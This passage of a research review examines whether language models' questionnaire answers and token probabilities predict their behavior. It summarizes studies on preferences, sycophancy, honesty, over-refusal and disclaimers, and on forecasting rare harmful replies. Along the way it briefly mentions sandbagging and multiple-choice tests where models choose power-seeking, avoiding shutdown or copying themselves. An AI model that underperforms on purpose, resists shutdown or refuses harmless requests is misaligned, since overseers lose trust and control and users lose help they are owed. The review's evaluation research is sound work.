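On the reading questions, Model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for its least-preferred entities to 89.5 percent for its most-preferred, despite a correlation of 0.64. That is about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427, a difference too small for a user to notice. A rank correlation can be high even when the differences are tiny, as long as the researcher asks enough questions to measure them. Model D was less accurate for the entities it ranked higher. It also refused reading questions about those entities more often,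 although it had refused to give advice about them less often. A model's preferences can therefore correlate with two kinds of refusal in opposite directions.

Finally, the researchers gave the models longer tasks with tools: 53 general research tasks from the GAIA test and 16 cybersecurity challenges from Cybench. The user again said that success would earn money for an entity, chosen from the model's five most and five least preferred. None of the models did significantly better for the entities it preferred. The researchers warn that the experiment could have missed small effects, and a rough calculation supports this. If a model solves 80 percent of the tasks and each run is independent, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points on GAIA and 8 on Cybench. It could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on reading.

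The experiments also used as little reasoning as each company's settings allowed. A model that writes out its reasoning might take more account of who benefits. Slama and colleagues were partly motivated by sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, but they didn't measure it directly.

### Questions about a specific action

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether more specific questions help. They adapted questionnaires from Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, which predicts an action from a person's intention to do it. That intention depends on the person's attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have. Armitage and Christian report that the theory accounted for 27 percent of the variation in behavior across 185 studies of people.

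Eleven models answered these questionnaires and did four tasks:

- In a card game, they chose how many cards to turn over, with some cards bringing rewards and others penalties.
- In a test of sycophancy, they answered a moral dilemma, saw someone else's conflicting opinion and answered again.
- In a test of honesty, they answered factual questions, gave their confidence, and later reviewed the answers and gave their confidence again.
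- In a text version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), they matched words in ways that could reveal stereotypes.

Each questionnaire had two versions about different policies, such as "independent judgment" and "defer when uncertain" for the sycophancy test. Each model answered both versions under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. The researchers then calculated how strongly each model's endorsement of a policy correlated, across its own runs, with how closely its behavior followed that policy. They did this once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation and once with the two in separate conversations. The last column shows the correlation between behavior in the two setups.

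| Task | Questionnaire and behavior, same conversation | Questionnaire and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior across the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When models answered and acted in the same conversation, the average correlation between their answers and actions was 0.40 without the implicit bias task, which is close to the figures for people, and 0.25 with it. Models differed a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.75, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53, so its answers tended to predict the opposite of what it did.

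For comparison, the models also took a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include agreeableness and openness. In each of the first three tasks, even the most predictive trait correlated with behavior at only 0.06 or 0.07. The questionnaire was reliable enough, particularly when the models played characters, that noise doesn't explain these weak correlations.

The specific questionnaires had another advantage, though. Their two versions created large differences in what the models endorsed, and could also push behavior in different directions in the same conversation. The trait questionnaire had only one version, so its scores could vary only with the temperature, seed and system prompt. There is no reason to expect a different random seed to change both a general trait and the model's card playing. Kocielnik and colleagues say they kept this asymmetry on purpose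 because they were testing specificity. That's reasonable, but the gap between 0.67 and 0.06 probably exaggerates the benefit of specific wording alone. When the researchers compared models with each other, a trait did predict behavior in one task, the card game, where models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks.

### When the question changes the behavior

Kocielnik and colleagues give two reasons why a self-report can match a later action. Training may have shaped both, which they call a common cause, or the questionnaire may influence the action because it is still in the conversation, which they call context priming. If the self-report and the action occur in separate conversations, only the common cause, of the two, can explain a match.

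Sycophancy is a clear case of priming. The correlation between the models' self-described and actual sycophancy fell from 0.47 when both were measured in the same conversation to about zero in separate conversations. The models described themselves in much the same way in both settings, but their behavior changed. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 rarely gave in to the other person's opinion when the questionnaire was in the conversation, but gave in most of the time when it wasn't. A safety test that asked about sycophancy and then measured it in the same conversation would have made these three models look far more independent than they normally are.

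Honesty is the best candidate for a common cause, since most of the correlation between self-reports and behavior remained when they were measured in separate conversations. But the average correlation depends heavily on Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97. Seven other models had correlations of 0.15 or less. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. Finding that one model's self-reports predict its behavior therefore gives little reason to expect the same of another model.

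The negative correlation for implicit bias is harder to interpret. Kocielnik and colleagues compare it to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. The correlation could also come from how they scored behavior. Suppose a model always rates its intention to sort words without bias at 5 and its intention to go by intuition at 2, and its answers are equally stereotyped whichever version it has seen. Those answers might score 0.2 out of 1 for matching the "unbiased" policy and 0.8 for matching the "intuitive" one. The higher rating always goes with the lower score, so the correlation is −1 even though the model's behavior never changed.

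Two other results support this explanation. Most of the models gave strongly stereotyped answers in both kinds of conversation. When the researchers compared the two versions within each setting, using the unadjusted bias score, the correlation was only 0.16 and no longer negative. So there is good evidence that these models state an intention they don't carry out, but not that a stronger intention makes them more biased.

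The researchers also had each model play 30 different characters, to test whether a stable identity would bring its self-reports closer to its behavior. Playing a character made the self-reports more consistent across conversations in 75 percent of the combinations of model and task. But it didn't restore the link between self-reports and behavior in any of the nine models that had lacked it in separate conversations.

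### Values in the abstract and in a dilemma

A question about values leaves out most of the situation in which the model will act. Mahajan and colleagues had 24 models choose between pairs of values, drawn from a list of 16 such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, and ranked the values by how often each won. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, where each option favored different values. The correlation between the two rankings depended a lot on whether the models had to choose:

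| Question about values | Dilemma | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "depends" or "equal" | Must choose | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "depends" or "equal" | May answer "depends" or "equal" | Near zero or negative for many models |

Forcing a choice mixes firm preferences with arbitrary ones. A model might consistently put truthfulness above creativity but have no view on privacy versus respect. If it has to choose, it may pick privacy just because privacy comes first, and the ranking gives both answers equal weight. When "depends" and "equal" are allowed, the model can decline to choose where it has no clear view, and the researchers leave those comparisons out. Strong, unmixed attitudes also tend to be better predictors of behavior in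 people.

When asked about values in the abstract, the models gave neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 80 percent of them, only 24 pairs are left to rank the values with. Those 24 can still be informative if they reflect firm preferences.

In the dilemmas, the same freedom had the opposite effect. Many models answered "depends" or "equal" so often that few decisive choices remained, and the rankings built from them were mostly noise. The near-zero correlation therefore doesn't mean that the models' values had no influence. The forced dilemma is the better guide for an agent that must either send an email or not send it. The version that allows neutral answers is more realistic for an adviser, but a ranking of values can't predict a neutral answer, which is then the most common response.

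Requiring models to choose an answer may also have hidden an improvement in newer models. When models could be neutral about values but had to choose in the dilemmas, the more capable ones had higher correlations (0.58 across 16 models). This pattern did not appear when they had to choose in both. The result is tentative because there were so few models, and a second way of calculating the correlation gave a weaker result that could be due to chance.

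Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values in its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. A few small models then matched their rankings slightly better, but many others, including all the Claude models, matched them less well. In the sycophancy test, by contrast, a questionnaire about the coming task changed behavior greatly. A list of 16 abstract values gives a model much less guidance about what to do next. An earlier study by Andy Liu and others, which the paper cites, improved the match by about 23 percent with three values but only 4 percent with six.

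Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared 23 general questions with specific scenarios. They asked each general question in ten paraphrases and measured how far the share of answers favoring a principle changed in the scenarios:

D = |P(principle | scenario) − P(principle | general question)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in half the scenarios, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers put each question in a new conversation because they had noticed that a model's answers otherwise tend to be consistent with its earlier ones.

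Not all of these differences are inconsistencies. In one pair, the general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the scenario, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000, and chooses between two women. A model can consistently answer that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman. In another pair, the model first answers whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then completes a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". The format doesn't allow "they", the response that would best fit a principle of avoiding stereotypes.

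### Descriptions of general habits

The Big Five questionnaire was written for people, so its traits may not describe how language models differ. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Their answers formed five groups, and the scores for all five were very reliable (Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93).

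To see how the models behaved, Contreras gave them 20 ordinary user requests and collected 2,500 replies. People rated 300 of them on the same five traits, and three other language models rated all 2,500. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Language-model ratings and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
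| Deference (stays in scope and withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (is cautious and refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles, disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The right-hand column shows that models differ in ways that observers can detect. Noise in the human ratings limited how strongly self-reports could correlate with them, but the limits were still between 0.55 and 0.78. Ratings of guardedness were the most reliable, yet models' descriptions of their own guardedness did not help predict them. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

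With only 25 models, the figures for single traits are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for responsiveness runs from −0.21 to 0.46, so self-report could be moderately useful for that trait. The average is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Self-report predicted verbosity best, but that interval also includes zero, and models that called themselves verbose hardly wrote more words (0.12).

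For the seven models with available answer probabilities, scores calculated from those probabilities correlated at 0.999 with scores from the 30 written answers, so neither set of scores could predict behavior much better than the other.

Contreras concludes that the gap lies in self-report itself, since it persists with traits taken from models' own behavior. The experiment makes human vocabulary a much less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out the type of question. Asking whether a model tends to be cautious doesn't specify which requests, which users or how cautious. The questions also don't mention other models for comparison, so two models that behave identically could rate themselves 3 and 5. Contreras included some self-report questions that describe a scenario and offer four responses. For the same habits, these ranked the models in an order unrelated to the ranking from the direct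 questions (correlation −0.07).

The result also depended on who rated the replies. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who used only language models as raters, which is common because it is cheap, would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked. The difference between the two correlations was barely statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated.

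### Which questions predict

The drop from 0.98 to 0.09 across these studies may not come entirely from worse matching between question and action, because the correlations measure different things. Slama and colleagues predicted which entities a given model would favor, and Mahajan and colleagues did the same for values. Contreras predicted which models would be more cautious or verbose than others. A model's preferences could predict its own choices very well even if its self-ratings were useless for comparing it with other models.

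Slama's study provides the fairest test of the correspondence principle because it varied the action while keeping the models, entities and preference scores the same. Preference scores had correlations of at least 0.94 with recommending one of two entities, between 0.57 and 0.83 with refusing to recommend, and between −0.24 and 0.64 with accuracy on reading questions. For a preference to be predictive, the action had to involve the same entity and a similar judgment about it, which fits Ajzen and Fishbein's finding that the target and the action both need to match.

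Context needs to match too, at least for behavior that depends on it. The sycophancy questionnaire covered the action it was meant to predict, but that behavior changed when the questionnaire was not in the conversation. To predict what a model will do for users who have never asked it about sycophancy, a researcher has to give the questionnaire in one conversation and observe the behavior in another. The correlation will often be lower, but it will apply to those users.

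Allowing "no preference" as an answer also helps, because a ranking full of arbitrary choices predicts actions poorly. Researchers should record how often the model gives this answer instead of just discarding those responses, since a model with no clear preference between two charities may well give different advice each time.

There is less evidence that asking for choices predicts a model's actions better than asking for self-ratings. The choices in these studies were usually about something specific, while the ratings were often about general habits, so the advantage may come from being specific. Kocielnik's honesty questionnaire used ratings and still predicted behavior well in a few models.

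The surest way to predict whether a model will recommend one charity over another is to describe a realistic donor and ask which charity it would recommend. But such a closely matched question is practically a trial run of the advice, and the answer may not apply to refusals or to the model's work on other tasks. A general questionnaire would save researchers from testing each action separately, but so far such questionnaires have predicted very little.

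## Whether answer probabilities predict actions

Answer probabilities predict a model's reply to the same prompt almost by definition, because the model samples its reply from them. Showing that they also predict what the model does in a different task requires separate evidence. The best-known forecasting results concern the same prompt or similar ones, and there is much less evidence about different tasks.

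### The same prompt

If the action is a single token and the model always picks the more probable option, its answer probabilities determine what it does. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four open models label 768 patient records as HIGH or LOW risk for diabetes, and took each label from the next-token probabilities. If a clinic's software acted on the label, the same probabilities would determine the clinic's decision.

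But the reading applies only to that exact prompt. The researchers also told the models how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. A model should move toward HIGH as missed cases become worse and toward LOW as false alarms become worse. In the main test, the two larger models did this with the original wording but not with either of two paraphrases, and the two smaller models failed with all three wordings.

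### Forecasting rare replies

Developers often want to know how a model will respond to untested prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of test queries to forecast the worst result in a much larger set. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled reply shows a particular behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If a model gives those instructions in 1 of every 1,000 replies and refuses in the rest, the elicitation probability is 0.001, but a test with one reply would almost certainly record a refusal.

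These small probabilities add up. If the model replies once to each of n queries, the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the queries' elicitation probabilities. For 10,000 queries with a probability of 0.0001 each, the result is 63 percent.

Usually a few queries carry most of the risk, so the method forecasts the highest elicitation probability:

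1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share S of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score that one query in n should reach is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability by p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

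(The paper prints a minus sign before b in the last step, which doesn't follow from the fitted line.)

The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The highest value in a large sample often approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line when plotted this way. Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument for expecting the same pattern in language models, so the main evidence for the method is how well it works.

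Suppose one query in 100 on the fitted line has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Then a is −5.68 and b is −15.58. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, the score is −0.72 and the corresponding elicitation probability is 0.13.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |
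| 100,000 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.26 |

The logarithm of the probability moves a third of the way to zero with each row. If a developer tested 1,000 queries and none worked much more often than one time in a hundred, they would therefore expect one of the next 100,000 to work about one time in eight.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and had a model write 100,000 queries for each. They used as few as 100 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. Their method fits a line to the top ten scores, and for comparison they also fitted a normal curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

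| What they forecast | Line through top ten | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of one particular harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries that make a key word likely | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned choice likely | 1.0 | 4.1 |

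The method is usually about right but occasionally very wrong. Its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, yet 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. These large errors mostly involve tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

In most of these tests, the researchers compared the forecasts with other calculated probabilities rather than with replies the model wrote. They came closest to measuring actual behavior with Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked for the key word. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 powers of ten. When no test query produced the key word more than half the time but a later query did, the forecast predicted this in 75 percent of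 cases. Checking for the key word is a rough test, because a refusal that mentioned it would also count.

To test for "misaligned actions", Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields like sales and medicine. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They started the model's reply with "My answer is option (" and read the probability of each letter. The forecasts were good, but the tests are easy to overrate because the forecasts show only how the probability of a letter varies between system prompts. The researchers warn that multiple-choice answers might not reflect what the model does with more open-ended prompts.

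### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that users may put a new model to new uses.

Drawing the test set from the same distribution as deployment isn't enough if the test set misses a rare kind of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts, so a random test set of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts doesn't show how well the optimized attacks work.

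They then tried the forecast on real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecasts from 44 prompts were too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the typical forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. These are deliberately the worst cases, and 44 prompts is fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. With a similar score for Qwen3-0.6B, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts but too high from 5,000 or 25,000. More test data doesn't reliably remove the error, and it is hard to know in advance whether a forecast will be too high or too low.

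Measuring very small elicitation probabilities is also expensive. If a harmful reply appears one time in a million, a researcher needs millions of samples to see a few. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the cost by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model and giving each harmful reply a weight:

weight = P(reply | original model) / P(reply | altered model)

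If 200 of 1,000 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times more probable under that model than under the original, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the original is (200 / 1,000) × (1 / 1,000), or 0.0002. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), more precise estimates for single queries could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. Another method is to run a model on realistic user prompts and count failures, but it loses resolution when failures are rare, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out about a simulation that OpenAI uses.

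### The same scenario, a different kind of reply

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) took a small step toward a different task by keeping the scenario and changing only the form of the reply. They described government actions that restrict a right, for example during a natural disaster. They asked models to rate each action from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) and read the probabilities of the five digits where they could. They also had the models write a paragraph about each action, which GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale.

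The digit answers and the written paragraphs matched well for Qwen 2.5 72B and poorly for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also asked four people about 20 of the scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the people when answering with a digit, but nine did when writing paragraphs, mostly by endorsing more restrictions. Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring. Two human judges gave identical ratings to only 56 percent of a sample of paragraphs, although their ratings were nearly always within one point of each other. Still, the digits alone would have given little indication of how the models wrote about the same cases.

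### Questionnaires and the probabilities of real replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares eight open models' questionnaire answers with their replies to ordinary user queries. Each model filled in a long and a short questionnaire about ten values, such as benevolence and power, and a long and a short one about the Big Five personality traits. The researchers then calculated how likely each model was to give certain prewritten replies to 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums.

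Each query came with five replies. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in the short questionnaires and rated how close the replies were to their own thinking. If people who scored higher on benevolence tended to rate a reply as closer to their own view, with a correlation of at least 0.30, the reply received a benevolence tag. A model's score for a value v is

score(v) = average over queries of [average of log P(reply | query) over the replies tagged v]

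Ranking the values by these scores gives a profile to compare with the questionnaires. The table shows average rank correlations across the eight models.

| Comparison | Ten values | Five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

For values, the correlation between reply probabilities and the long questionnaire ranged across models from −0.08 for Qwen3-30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B. With only five traits to rank, the correlations for individual models are too noisy to mean much.

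The figures of about 0.75 are closer to reliability figures than to the correlation one would expect between two different kinds of measure, because the two questionnaires in each pair have the same format and the short personality questionnaire is an abridged version of the long one. A fairer comparison is with people. In the same dataset, people's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they would identify with, so the questionnaires and the replies are at least somewhat related.

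### Why the questionnaires look so consistent

Song and colleagues also checked whether items meant to measure the same value got similar scores. In the long values questionnaire, the value an item was meant to measure explained 53 percent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 23 percent when the labels were random. It explained about 4 percent of the variation in the reply probabilities, no better than random labels.

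They attribute this to the obvious purpose of questionnaire items. An item about having "a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness, and a model can answer all such items the same way without being agreeable in its replies to users. The models were good at identifying what questionnaire items measured (F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect) but very bad at doing so for the replies (0.09).

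To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote the items to be less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49 to 24 percent in the personality questionnaire and from 53 to 43 percent in the values questionnaire, though the second drop could be due to chance. Agreement with the reply probabilities rose somewhat. This is good evidence that obvious wording accounts for part of the consistency, though some rewritten items may also be poorer measures of the trait.

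The lack of consistency in the reply probabilities is harder to interpret, because the models may have no stable values in conversation or the tags may be too noisy to reveal them. With only about 46 ratings per reply, a correlation of 0.30 or more appears by chance about 2 percent of the time. Across 520 replies and 15 values and traits, chance alone could have produced around 170 of the 514 tags. The tags do contain some information, since people's ratings of the same replies showed a weak but clear grouping by value. But noise in the tags would also lower the correlations with the questionnaires, as it would for any unreliable measure.

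Song and colleagues also told seven models to answer as, for instance, a man or a woman, or a left-wing or a right-wing person, and compared the resulting changes in the models' values with real differences between such groups in a European survey. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of changes point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The average was 0.60 when values were measured with the long questionnaire and −0.03 when they were measured with reply probabilities.

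That average of about zero includes large negative and positive scores. The reply probabilities scored −0.59 for men and 0.62 for women, and −0.69 for right-wing and 0.65 for left-wing people. If one group in such a pair is above average on a value, the other tends to be below it, so their real differences point in roughly opposite directions. Scores like these would result if both personas changed the model's probabilities in nearly the same way. The instruction to play a character may have affected the probabilities more than the choice of character did.

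### Long replies and short ones

Song and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reply, which lowers the scores of longer replies. In Qwen2.5-72B, replies tagged for benevolence averaged −162 and those tagged for hedonism −205. If a typical token scores −1.5, the whole difference could be explained by the hedonism replies averaging 29 tokens longer. Benevolence came first in seven of the eight models and hedonism last in five. The models may well have similar values, but length could also explain the similar rankings, because every model scored the same texts.

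*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) averages per token instead, and counts the highest-scoring of six replies as the model's choice without having it write anything. When Song and colleagues tried averaging, the reply probabilities still agreed with the questionnaires much less than the questionnaires agreed with each other. But the correlations changed:

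| Reply probabilities compared with | Summed | Averaged per token |
|---|---|---|
| Long values questionnaire | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Short values questionnaire | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Long personality questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Short personality questionnaire | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The researchers describe their result as robust. This is true of the gap, but the weak positive correlation for values disappears under a different, equally common scoring method.

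Only the sum gives the actual probability of a text, and it must include the end of the reply, as it does in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026). Suppose a model begins its reply with "Yes" 60 percent of the time. After "Yes", it stops 10 percent of the time and adds ", definitely" 50 percent of the time. After "Yes, definitely", it stops 80 percent of the time. Without the ending, "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "Yes, definitely" has 0.30. Their probabilities as complete replies are 0.06 and 0.24, so "Yes, definitely" is the more likely reply.

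### Probabilities in place of behavior

A log-probability of −162 is a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so the model will never write that exact reply. It could give benevolent advice in countless other wordings, and the researcher would need their total probability to predict whether it will. Jones and colleagues faced the same problem with their single harmful sentences, so they also sampled replies and looked for a key word anywhere in them.

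To check that the ready-made replies were plausible, Song and colleagues sampled ten replies to each query from each model and ranked them with the five ready-made ones by log-probability. The best ready-made reply typically came fourth out of 15. For the two Gemma models it typically came eleventh, behind everything the model had written itself. For both GPT-OSS models it typically came first, perhaps because it was shorter than what those models write. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking doesn't show how often a model would produce such replies.

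The study therefore shows that questionnaires poorly predict certain reply probabilities. It doesn't show that those probabilities predict the values people would find in the model's own replies, because nobody rated the replies the researchers sampled. The researchers avoided such ratings because they considered labeling free text for values very error-prone. That is a fair concern, but Contreras had people rate models' real replies on five traits, so the prediction could be tested. A researcher could calculate a profile from one set of queries, sample replies to another set, and have people rate those replies without knowing the profile.

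The existing evidence from separate tasks isn't encouraging. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that models' values, including those taken from probabilities, mostly correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with the models' ratings of actions in everyday scenarios. Those ratings are themselves only stated opinions about actions.

### Who can read the probabilities

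All of this requires access to token probabilities, which many researchers don't have for the models they care about. Song and colleagues used only open models for this reason. Samway and colleagues list DeepSeek V3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 as models that returned log-probabilities, but not the Claude and Gemini models in the same study. Most of Jones's team worked at Anthropic and could calculate probabilities for Claude models, which an outside evaluator may be unable to do. These models are no longer new, and access can change with each release, so researchers have to check each model's documentation.

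Samway and colleagues sampled ten answers when probabilities were unavailable. Ten samples are enough to find a model's usual answer but not a rare one. Someone without access to the probabilities can still use the forecasting method by sampling, but the test with Claude 3.5 Haiku took at least a million replies.

### Reading the first token of a long reply

Even with full access, the first token may be a poor guide to the rest of the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the risk of a password leak as the probability that the reply's first token was the password. When they sampled longer replies from one set of models, 388 replies contained the password, and in 170 of those it appeared only after the first token.

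First-token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it replies. In an early experiment, the same researchers tried to limit how much training changed their models by comparing first-token probabilities before and after. For Qwen3, the first token begins the reasoning rather than the reply. By this measure some of the trained models had hardly changed, but at the first token of the actual reply every one of them now put almost all the probability on a pair of asterisks. Most replies the researchers sampled from three of these model sizes consisted of asterisks.

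A researcher can turn the reasoning off, or score a reply as if it followed the prompt directly, but either method measures the model without its usual reasoning. The GPT-OSS models normally reason before they answer, and they could do so when filling in the questionnaires, but Song and colleagues scored the ready-made replies directly after the prompt. For those two models, the missing reasoning may explain part of the gap between questionnaires and replies. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* reports results with and without reasoning separately, which seems the right practice.

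Reading the probabilities after the reasoning saves little work, because a researcher still has to average over many chains of thought. If half the chains end with a 0.98 probability of answering A and half with 0.02, averaging those probabilities gives an estimate with only 8 percent less variance than counting the written answers.

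## Both measures tested against the same actions

Comparing how well answer probabilities and stated answers predict a model's actions requires testing both against the same actions. Most of the evidence so far comes from studies that used only one of the two, with different models, questions and tasks, so their correlations don't show which is the better predictor. A few studies come closer to a direct comparison, but the best of them measure a model's confidence in its answers rather than its preferences.

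### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses one model and a long list of items, such as pairs of charities. For each item, the researcher asks the model a question and records both its answer probabilities and its stated answers. The researcher then observes the action, such as the advice the model gives, in a new conversation that doesn't contain the earlier answer. A regression finds the weights that best predict the action from the two measures:

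action = a + b₁ × answer probability + b₂ × stated answer

When a regression predicts the model's actions from both measures, removing each measure in turn shows how much explained variation it adds to the other, its incremental validity. Adding a predictor never worsens the fit on the data used to fit the regression, so the researcher should check whether the measure also improves predictions on new items.

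The test is useful only where the two measures can differ by more than sampling noise, for example because the model reasons before it answers. The test also needs enough stated answers that this noise doesn't determine the result.

Both measures also have to refer to the same answer. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared token probabilities with stated confidence on exam questions in African languages, using a different prompt for each measure. The two prompts led models to the same option only 73 percent of the time, so on the other questions the two confidence scores referred to different answers. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), even when the answers are the same, which measure looks better can depend on how the researcher compares them.

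The test should also include a prediction made without consulting the model, since a measure may predict which charity a model recommends only because most models would recommend it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the average behavior of other models predicted what a model did with a mean score of 0.53, compared with 0.04 for the model's own answers to abstract questions about itself. Models that predicted their own behavior after seeing their past results scored 0.19, while an outside analyst given the same results scored 0.28.

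### A worked example with 24 models

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, measured altruism in 24 models in three ways. In an association test adapted from the Implicit Association Test, the models sorted words like "generous" and "greedy" under "self-interest" or "other-interest". In a questionnaire, they rated themselves on 15 statements. To measure behavior, Andric gave them 17 scenarios in which they had to answer A or B to advise a friend, for instance on whether to keep $100 or donate it.

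Across the models, association scores correlated with altruistic choices at 0.224, self-report correlated with them at 0.363, and the two measures correlated with each other at 0.344. These three numbers are enough to work out the regression:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two measures' correlations with behavior, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Together the measures explain 14.3% of the variation in behavior. Associations alone explain 5.0%, and self-report alone explains 13.2%. Adding associations to self-report therefore explains another 1.1 percentage points, while adding self-report to associations explains another 9.3 points.

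It would be easy to conclude that asking models directly works better, but 24 models are too few to show it. Neither addition is statistically significant. The difference between the two correlations isn't either, according to a standard test for correlations that share a variable:

z = (z₂ − z₁) × √((N − 3) / (2(1 − r₁₂)h))

N is the number of models, z₁ and z₂ are the correlations after Fisher's transformation, ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), and h is a correction, which is 1.06 here. The transformed correlations are 0.228 and 0.380, which gives a z of about 0.6, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual level. If the true correlations equaled those Andric observed, a study would need about 475 models for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

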